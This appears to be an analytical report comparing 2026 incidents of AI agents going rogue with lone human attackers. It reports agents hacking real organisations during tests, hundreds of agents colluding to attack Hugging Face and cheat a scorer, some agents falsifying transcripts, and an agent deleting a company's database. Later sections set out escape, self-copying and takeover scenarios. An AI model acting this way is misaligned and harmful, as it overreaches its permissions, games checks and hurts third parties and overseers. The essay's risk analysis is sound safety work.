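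A second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a much lower rate. It covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into a real organisation. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

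Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and attacked the same real company, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. The model extracted login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

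In the sixth run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

Each of these break-ins took only one instance. Anthropic reports stolen credentials and exposed data but no deleted data, and it does not say how long the runs lasted. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover them until late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

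Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. It became more worried about Mythos 5 after it edited the record of that run to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. This matters for judging the risk in ordinary use, because better test set-ups would correct an agent's false belief that a target is simulated but not a willingness to attack targets that may well be real.

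### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model by having an agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A single agent did this, apparently in no more than about an hour, between roughly 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June.

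The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records or deleted anything. The information the agent reached included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By contrast, a 2024 attack on the Australian prescription service MediSecure exposed the details of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

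Most of the cost came from the reaction to the breach. The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and is considering new laws. OpenAI made the reaction worse by waiting to report the breach. It knew about the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, when it sent an email to a public inbox. Nobody read the email until the next day.

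The Medicare portal was one of several government sites affected. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

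### Hugging Face and the problem of counting agents

It is much harder to say what one agent did in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, than in the Medicare break-in, which a single agent carried out. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

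The agents all got their software from a shared service, which did not hide their activity from one another. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for another way to pass, noticed traces of other agents, and on 8 July one of them left a message asking for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the same message board. By 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

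Many of these agents were trying to get an automatic scorer to pass them on a task they could not do. They divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but give the rest useful information. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, according to METR's report. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group and because they tended to help their peers.

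The agents had begun communicating before the attack. OpenAI found that they had been leaving one another notes since May, during training. In late June its staff traced suspicious traffic to agents using the software service as a message board, but decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, they took the service offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company failed to act on.

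The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details that its users had accidentally exposed online. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories, some private data and many credentials. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

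A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR's investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

It is unclear how many agents the attack needed. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one instance of an unreleased model. METR's account credits one agent with finding working login details and the first weakness, and another with being the first to run its own commands on the servers. The investigators also think agents working together passed milestones that none could have reached alone, but their examples mostly involve tricking the scorer. So a few of the 700 agents, or even one, might have been able to do most of the damage to Hugging Face.

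Counting this as one incident leaves out how many agents took part, but counting it as 700 harmful agents suggests that each went wrong separately, when most of them joined something that others had started.

In this case too, later runs could continue what earlier ones had started, so the shortness of a run did not limit the agents' aims as it is supposed to. Messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped, and a later agent took over from the one that had started it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service.

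Some of the details may be wrong. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. At least 96 of those transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the team found were small tests, but larger ones might have been harder to spot.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

An agent can also destroy data without breaking into anything. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account. The agent was doing routine work on a test version of the software when it hit a problem with login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

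PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also allowed its holder to delete storage. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because the hosting company, Railway, kept them in the same volume. The most recent other copy was three months old, and customers arrived at car-rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Railway recovered the data within days, so the lasting loss seems to have been small.

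Afterwards, the agent wrote a list of the rules it had broken. Some news reports called this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The founder was an angry customer and may not be impartial, though the main facts of the deletion do not seem to be in dispute.

Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds, but the speed was due more to the key than to the AI, since a person with the same key could have deleted the volume just as fast. The Akhter twins' deletion of government databases also depended on access, but at PocketOS nobody meant any harm.

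### How the damage compares with the human cases

None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the money lost. The most serious incident involving live data in Anthropic's review exposed a few hundred rows, while Matthew Lane stole data on about 70 million people from PowerSchool. The agents by themselves did far less harm than Jérôme Kerviel, who lost €4.9 billion, or the pilot who crashed the Germanwings plane.

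The Hugging Face attack came closest to large-scale harm. The agents gained the ability to change the company's private source code. Many other organisations download models and data from its site, so harmful changes might have spread through a trusted supplier, as NotPetya did. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody merged or released it.

These incidents caused little damage, but that is weak evidence of how much harm such agents could do if they tried. The agents were trying to pass a test, answer a question or fix a bug, and destroying things would not usually have helped.

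These incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents do such things. The rate in AISI's 122 runs is almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Much of the gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including failed ones, on two related challenges with open internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a very large collection of tests.

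Both rates probably overstate the risk from the same models in ordinary use. The testers had switched off safeguards and told the agents to hack something, and some of the tasks were impossible. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, and OpenAI says its usual monitoring would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. These claims are plausible, but both companies have an interest in making them. Filters against hacking might not have protected PocketOS, whose agent was a commercial product doing ordinary work.

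There have almost certainly been more incidents than are publicly known. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a similar search of its own records. At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it. OpenAI is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026), so it may find more.

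Searching more runs doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's search covered "billions" of training and test runs, but the company has not published how many of them went wrong. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had looked through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. That is reassuring about Australian government sites, but it is little evidence about other targets.

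Outside investigators could provide better evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to examine whether agents would have done something worse under different circumstances. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover that question.

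## Where a lone human is a poor model for an AI instance

Because the agents in these incidents had little reason to destroy anything, people who wanted to do harm are still better evidence of what a hostile agent could do. But using their record this way means assuming that an AI instance resembles a person in six respects:

- Harmful aims and great skill come together as rarely in AI instances as in people.
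- An instance gets about as much done in an hour as a person does.
- It covers about as many trades as one person.
- It remains a single agent for its whole run.
- It can reach the same amplifiers.
- It is as likely to give up, and others are as likely to notice and stop it.

A lone human differs from an AI instance in several ways, most of which make the human record understate the damage an instance could do. For killing, at least, the record may overstate it, because people have bodies and AI instances don't.

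### Motive and skill

Most people who could do enormous harm don't want to. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two "may even be negatively correlated". His example is a plague. Someone able to release one is probably a biologist with years of training, a stable temperament and a career to lose, whereas a disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands of people probably lacks the skill. Amodei treats Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax mailer, and Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, as rare exceptions.

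Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in a million wants to kill as many people as possible, and one in 10,000 has the skill to kill thousands. If the two are unrelated, one adult in ten billion has both, so the expected number among the world's roughly 6 billion adults is 0.6. If skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive, the expected number falls to 0.06. But if everyone with the motive could get the skill from an AI model, 6,000 people would have both.

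Amodei worries mainly about this last case, in which a person has the motive and AI supplies the skill. An instance that goes wrong by itself already has the skill. The years of training that make a person dangerous also give colleagues time to notice that something is wrong, and give the person more to lose. But an instance, however skilled, can pick up a harmful aim mid-run from a planted instruction or a false belief. In one of Amodei's examples, a model concludes that it is playing a video game and has to defeat everyone else. Anthropic's test incidents involved a milder version of this mistake, since the models had been told that their targets were simulated.

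Research on why terrorism is rare also suggests that the record reflects a shortage of willing people. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gave three reasons: attacks are harder to organise than they look, there are few terrorists, and small attacks don't impress the supporters whom groups like al-Qaeda need to impress. The first and last reasons apply mainly to groups. Schneier thought a loner willing to die could mount an effective attack after a few days of planning. The shortage of willing people therefore explains most of the rarity of lone attacks.

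He came to a similar view about computer attacks. In a comment that Security Boulevard (2018) republished, he agreed that cyberterrorism is rare partly because violent people and technical people have different motives, but he thought the small number of terrorists mattered more. After the London Bridge attack, Fortune (2017) asked why such attacks were not happening almost daily, when tens of thousands of men of military age might hold extremist views. Far more people seem to approve of violence than are ready to commit it.

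If few people have tried, more attempts would probably produce a worse case than the worst so far. Under a power law, the typical size of the largest event grows in proportion to the number of events raised to the power 1 ÷ (α − 1). With an α of 2.4, roughly the value for terrorist attacks in general, ten times as many attempts would make the largest about five times deadlier. The increase for lone gunmen would probably be smaller, because their death tolls seem to have a thinner tail.

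Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people who want to kill at random are often disturbed and impatient, so they may never carry out a months-long project, even with an AI model guiding them. They may also dislike biological weapons, which could infect the attacker and don't fit the military fantasies many of them have. He replies that this is weak protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists can be very patient. He would still bet that an attack won't come as soon as one becomes widely possible.

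The objection has some merit for people working alone with AI help, such as the low-skilled hacker who got into 14 companies and then did little with the access. It is much weaker for an AI instance with a harmful aim of its own, because the instance would not depend on a person's patience.

It is safer to assume that the human record understates what a skilled instance with a harmful aim could do, even though the training that makes a model skilled may also make it well behaved, much as a long education selects for stable people. Companies try to train models that are both, but in AISI's July tests, one of the more capable models, Mythos 5, took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. A single agent took most of these actions, so the tests are only weak evidence that a model can be skilled without being well behaved.

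### Speed

An AI instance can read and write much faster than a person, but thinking faster doesn't make a delivery arrive sooner. If screen work means everything a person would do at a computer, the time a task takes is:

total time = waiting time + (screen work ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a task takes a person 400 hours, 100 of them waiting and 300 doing screen work. An instance that does the screen work ten times faster needs 100 + 30 = 130 hours, so it finishes the whole task only about three times faster. If it does the screen work a hundred times faster, it still needs 103 hours. However fast the instance is, it can't finish the task more than four times faster, because the 100 hours of waiting remain.

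The result depends heavily on how much of the time is spent waiting. If only 10 of the 400 hours are waiting, the tenfold speed-up cuts the total to 49 hours, about an eighth as long. If 300 are waiting, the total falls only to 310 hours. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but says the response time of the physical world or of other software may limit it.

Several things set the waiting time:

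- Other people have to answer a message, approve a payment or open an office.
- Websites limit how many requests they accept, and large files take time to copy.
- Physical processes run at their own pace. The Germanwings aircraft took about ten minutes to come down, whatever the co-pilot did at his keyboard.
- Markets have to move. Nick Leeson could buy futures in seconds, but most of his losses built up over about three weeks.
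- The right moment has to come, such as the captain leaving the cockpit.

An instance can cut some of the time it loses to waiting by sending a hundred messages at once and working on something else in the meantime, or by choosing a target that requires little waiting. It can probably save the most time in attacks on computers, because software responds much faster than people do.

The formula also leaves out sleep and weekends. A person working 40 hours a week needs seven and a half weeks for 300 hours of screen work, even if all the waiting falls outside working hours. The instance in the example can finish in about five and a half days by working day and night. It is therefore almost ten times faster in calendar time, though only three times faster in hours.

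An AI instance can work without sleep, which matters when reading claims about attackers who use AI. Investigators judged that a three-day intrusion into a company's cloud systems would normally have taken one person several weeks. If "several" means three, the attack was seven times faster in calendar time. But three 40-hour working weeks are 120 hours, and the attack took 72, so much of the advantage may have come from working through the night.

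The months that lone attackers spend preparing are an even worse guide to how long an instance would need. They probably spend much of that time hesitating or on ordinary life, which an instance doesn't have. So a person taking six months to prepare is weak evidence that an instance couldn't prepare within one run, though getting materials or a job would still take time.

Speed matters again once the harm starts, because defenders usually respond at human speed. If an instance finishes before anyone looks at an alarm, there is effectively no defence against it. Human saboteurs with the right access have sometimes been fast enough too, as when Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 government databases in under an hour. The human record is therefore already a fair guide to deletions like that. It understates the possible damage most when the work would take a person weeks but an instance could do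 it in a few hours.

### Breadth

People acting alone seldom know several fields well, and knowing two has made some of them much more dangerous. Jérôme Kerviel's earlier jobs in trade processing and compliance probably helped him make fictitious trades look real, and Leeson kept the records of his own trades. By contrast, Ilya Lichtenstein could steal bitcoin but struggled to launder it.

One AI instance can write software, read contracts in several languages and draft a convincing letter to an accountant, so it can attempt schemes for which a person would need accomplices. Schneier notes that involving a lot of people makes an attacker more likely to get caught. This protection weakens if a single agent can do everyone's job, because fewer people know about the scheme and might talk.

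An AI instance's broad knowledge can replace an accomplice who would supply a missing skill, but some tasks need a second person because the rules require one. If a bank requires two managers to approve a transfer, an instance that knows all about banking still needs both approvals. It might get them by deceiving somebody or stealing a login, so the rule works only if the two accounts are properly separate.

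An instance may also fail where a specialist would not, as when agents deleted a bicycle retailer's data by mistake. Small weaknesses matter more in long tasks, because one bad step can spoil the rest. A chain of 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack on a company network, succeeds only 19% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time (0.95³²). If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chain succeeds 52% of the time.

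The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent can't retry a failed step. Real agents often can, so they may do better than it suggests. But some mistakes, such as setting off an alarm, allow no second attempt. A human specialist who is worse than the instance at 30 of the steps may still do more damage if the instance fails at the other two.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, thought that AI tools could already handle most stages of a computer attack separately. They thought the tools were weakest at deciding on their own what to do at the end of an attack, and that the main remaining problem was joining them into one reliable system. They warned that success in tidy tests doesn't show that a system can cope with real networks.

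That assessment is more than a year old, and agents have since linked many stages of an attack, both in AISI's tests and against real websites. In real attacks, agents still seem better at getting in than at using what they find. The human record therefore probably understates the range of what one instance could attempt, but not necessarily how often it would succeed.

### Number

Unlike a person acting alone, an AI instance may be able to start other instances or persuade them to help. Once it does, the most damage one person has done is no longer a sensible guide.

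Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made an influential argument on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers even if none of them were much cleverer than a person. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computers could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

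The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies. The estimates are very uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend much on them. Even if the estimated number of copies is a thousand times too high, there would still be 300,000, which is more than the number of people most companies employ.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few such systems, which is the scenario most relevant to a lone instance. A single AI might then break into enough servers to make some copies of itself, find a few human helpers, and earn money and use it to grow.

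He assumes that the copies work towards a common aim and sets aside the question of why they would. That question is crucial here because a fresh copy doesn't automatically share the first one's aim. The first instance has to pass it on, by writing the new copy's instructions or by persuading agents that are already running. The Hugging Face attack suggests this is possible, but those agents had similar tasks and something to gain, so other agents might be harder to recruit.

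Money and computers also limit growth. Suppose an instance starts one copy a day and every copy does the same. After 20 days there would be more than a million, but at $10 a day each they would cost over $10 million a day. An instance with a small budget would have to earn or steal the rest of the money. Criminals using victims' AI accounts have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, enough to pay for roughly 200 to 400 campaigns as expensive as the one against online shops that Gambit Security studied.

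If an instance starts copies of itself through an AI company's service, the company can shut them all down once it notices. An instance that copied the model's weights to other computers would be much harder to stop. The AI researcher David Krueger notes that models have often tried to do this in experiments, but nobody has publicly shown that a leading model has escaped this way.

Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. In a 2026 post he asks whether a single rogue AI could destroy humanity, and he thinks it depends on what opposes the AI. He describes an exercise in Washington based on AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. When the AI in the exercise openly went rogue, the players shut down all AI systems internationally, but securing everything took months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that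 it would eventually win.

Krueger thinks such an AI could probably beat human opponents by waiting and planning, but might do worse against other AI systems. When the players switched everything off, they also removed the systems that might have fought it. But keeping those systems would mean letting them act at superhuman speed, and people might then lose control of them too. He doubts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that well-behaved AI systems could copy any strategy a rogue one used and win because they had more resources.

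The exercise shows what a group of informed people found plausible, but it is weak evidence because the players decided how clever the AI was and what it could do. Krueger's general point still seems right. An instance that might succeed alone against far weaker opponents may fail against many equally capable defenders. Karnofsky also compares the AI systems' numbers and resources with those of their opponents, and his argument is strongest when most of the world's AI systems are on the same side.

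Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has written about rogue AI, compares the roughly 12 watts a human brain uses with the about a million watts used by a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. He thinks a single rogue AI could potentially do a lot of damage with that much power. But the million watts are for training a model, and one running instance normally uses far less. The comparison is better evidence that the computing power behind "one agent" can vary widely than that an ordinary instance has the power of 80,000 brains.

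Some of today's agents can start other agents and share work with them, though their numbers can't grow without limit. An estimate can therefore reasonably treat an instance as one worker only if its operator controls how many copies it can start, what they can spend and which other agents it can talk to.

### Body and access

The deadliest people in the record needed to be physically present or to hold a position of trust. The Happy Land arsonist had to carry his fuel to the club, and an airline had to put Andreas Lubitz at the controls. Software can't carry fuel to a building by itself, and it can fly an aircraft only if someone connects it to the controls or it gains access to the aircraft's systems on its own.

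The amplifiers in the human cases therefore differ a great deal in how easily software could reach them.

| Amplifier | Human example | Could software reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded building or street | Happy Land, Nice | Only through a machine or a person on the spot |
| Airliner | Germanwings | Only with control of the aircraft's systems |
| A bank's credit | Leeson, Kerviel | Yes, with a trading account |
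| Administrator rights | The Akhter deletions | Yes, and an agent has already deleted a company's database |
| Self-spreading code | Morris's worm | Yes, if enough machines share a flaw |
| Trusted software supplier | NotPetya | Yes, with access to the supplier |
| Industrial controls | The Queensland sewage attack | Sometimes, if they accept remote commands |

The human record is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much damage an AI instance could do to money and data, because most of the people who did that kind of damage used computers. It probably overstates how many deaths a typical AI instance could cause today, because the deadliest amplifiers in the table are the hardest for software to access.

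Amodei doesn't think the lack of a body gives much protection. Powerful AI could take control of existing robots, self-driving cars or laboratory equipment. People also already do a great deal of work for others they have never met, so an instance with money might hire someone. This is a serious objection, since the helper may not know what the work is for. But each helper could also cause the plan to fail, as when the open-source maintainer in AISI's tests refused the agent's malicious code.

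Dubber and Lazar point out that a robotic weapon runs out of fuel and ammunition and needs maintenance, so losing control of one is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They think computer attacks are more dangerous because software doesn't need those supplies and can copy itself. But software still needs electricity, computers and usually somebody's account, and others can cut these off.

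Dubber and Lazar are most concerned about agents that governments might build to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. They found no public evidence that any government had deployed a fully autonomous one. Losing control of such an agent would be much worse than losing control of an office assistant, because the agent's makers would already have given it destructive tools and a list of targets. The record of lone outsiders would be a poor guide to what it could do. The record of insiders would be a better one, though no insider in it started with quite that combination of tools and targets.

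Access can also change much faster for AI than for people. A pilot needs years of training before an airline lets them fly its aircraft, but a company can connect an agent to its payment system in an afternoon. If companies give agents more control over physical equipment, the lack of a body will matter less. The correction for access therefore has to be based on what a particular instance can reach, and it may be out of date after the next software update.

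### Detection and deterrence

People who plan violence often give themselves away. Most of the lone terrorists that Schuurman and colleagues studied did so. People also get tired, lose their nerve and worry about prison. An AI instance has no friends to confide in and doesn't need rest, and the threat of punishment may not deter it.

Deterrence probably explains little about the worst human cases. Many lone terrorists die in their attacks, and pilots who crash their own aircraft expect to die, so the threat of prison was never going to stop them. Fear of punishment matters more for people who never attempt an attack and so don't appear in the record, including the skilled people in Amodei's argument who have careers to lose. Removing that fear would probably increase the number of attempts more than the damage done by the most determined attackers.

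Working faster also gives others less time to notice the preparation. Suppose others have a 1% chance of discovering a plan on each day of preparation. The chance of discovery is then about 41% over the seven and a half weeks that the person in the earlier example needed, but only about 5% over the instance's five and a half days. Speed helps the instance in this way only if discovery depends on the number of days. If each suspicious action carries its own risk, doing the same actions faster doesn't reduce that risk, and a burst of activity may even be easier to see.

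AI instances have weaknesses that people don't. They usually leave a detailed record of their actions, and often of their reasoning, and they run on hardware that somebody else controls and can switch off. A company can also change a model after the first failure, so that later copies are less likely to repeat it.

These advantages help little if nobody checks what the agents are doing. AISI stopped its agents soon after noticing what they were doing, but OpenAI and Anthropic discovered their agents' break-ins only days or months later. Logs existed in these cases, but people can't read the logs of millions of runs, so companies rely on software to search them.

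Krueger doubts that logs are enough, because an agent might have tampered with them and because OpenAI relied heavily on AI to investigate its own incidents. The first worry has some support, since some of the Hugging Face agents falsified actions in their transcripts. Logs are still useful because the victim's own records provide an independent check, but the absence of bad behavior in a log is weaker evidence than it looks.

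Whether an instance can be switched off also depends on who owns the hardware. An AI company can stop a model on its own servers, but it can't stop a copy of a freely downloadable model on a criminal's computer. An instance that its operator watches closely probably couldn't continue for as long as lone humans have. One on stolen or hidden hardware may be able to continue for longer, because police can at least look for a person in the physical world.

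### Conquest by small groups as a rival reference class

If an instance can gather followers, solitary attackers may be the wrong people to compare it with. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of AI 2027, proposes three commanders of the early 1500s instead. He was answering the claim that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

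Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took its emperor hostage, lost control of the capital and came back for a final assault in May 1521. By then he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168 soldiers, when he reached the Inca empire in 1532 during a civil war and an epidemic. He seized the emperor and ruled through him for a time. Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a plan to control the most important ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand soldiers.

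Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer very large territories if its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', though not vastly better. The conquistadors at first knew little about the places they attacked, and they also fought one another. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A commander wins a small victory, gains allies from it and uses them in the next fight, so he never has to defeat everyone at once. An AI might similarly advise one human faction against another and end up in charge.

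The most common objection is that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and the Inca empire was already in turmoil when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first responded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Albuquerque, whose success neither plague nor civil war explains. But Albuquerque wanted only to hold ports, a much smaller goal than conquering an empire. The two cases that look most like a takeover both happened during epidemics, so the original caveat still seems sensible when using these cases to argue about AI in stable conditions.

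Choosing famous conquerors raises the same selection problem as listing famous attacks. Kokotajlo replies that three such successes from one small region in one period can't be a coincidence. He also says he predicted a third case before he found Albuquerque. That is better than picking all three afterwards, but he was still searching for successes. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too.

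Others doubt that the forces were small. By Kokotajlo's own figures, native allies made up about 99% of the army that took the Aztec capital. Many had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so one could equally describe the war as a local revolt that the Spanish joined and then exploited. Readers of the talk also pointed out that the Spanish left many native rulers and tribute systems in place for years. Taking over the top of an empire was much faster than controlling it. The Spanish did not fully dominate the Inca lands until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

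This objection weakens the claim that a few hundred men defeated millions, but it supports Kokotajlo's account of how they won. The invaders increased their power by exploiting existing quarrels. An AI that could make credible offers to rival companies or governments might do the same, though it is unclear whether people would trust it. The conquistadors could claim to represent a powerful king, and their allies did not know how they would behave after victory.

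The cases also differ greatly from a single agent in a single run. Even Cortés started with hundreds of men and needed about two years. Cases like his are therefore little help in estimating what one instance could do in an afternoon. The record of insiders and hackers is a much better guide to that. Cases like his become more relevant if an AI keeps running for months, out of reach of the people who could switch it off, and wins allies.
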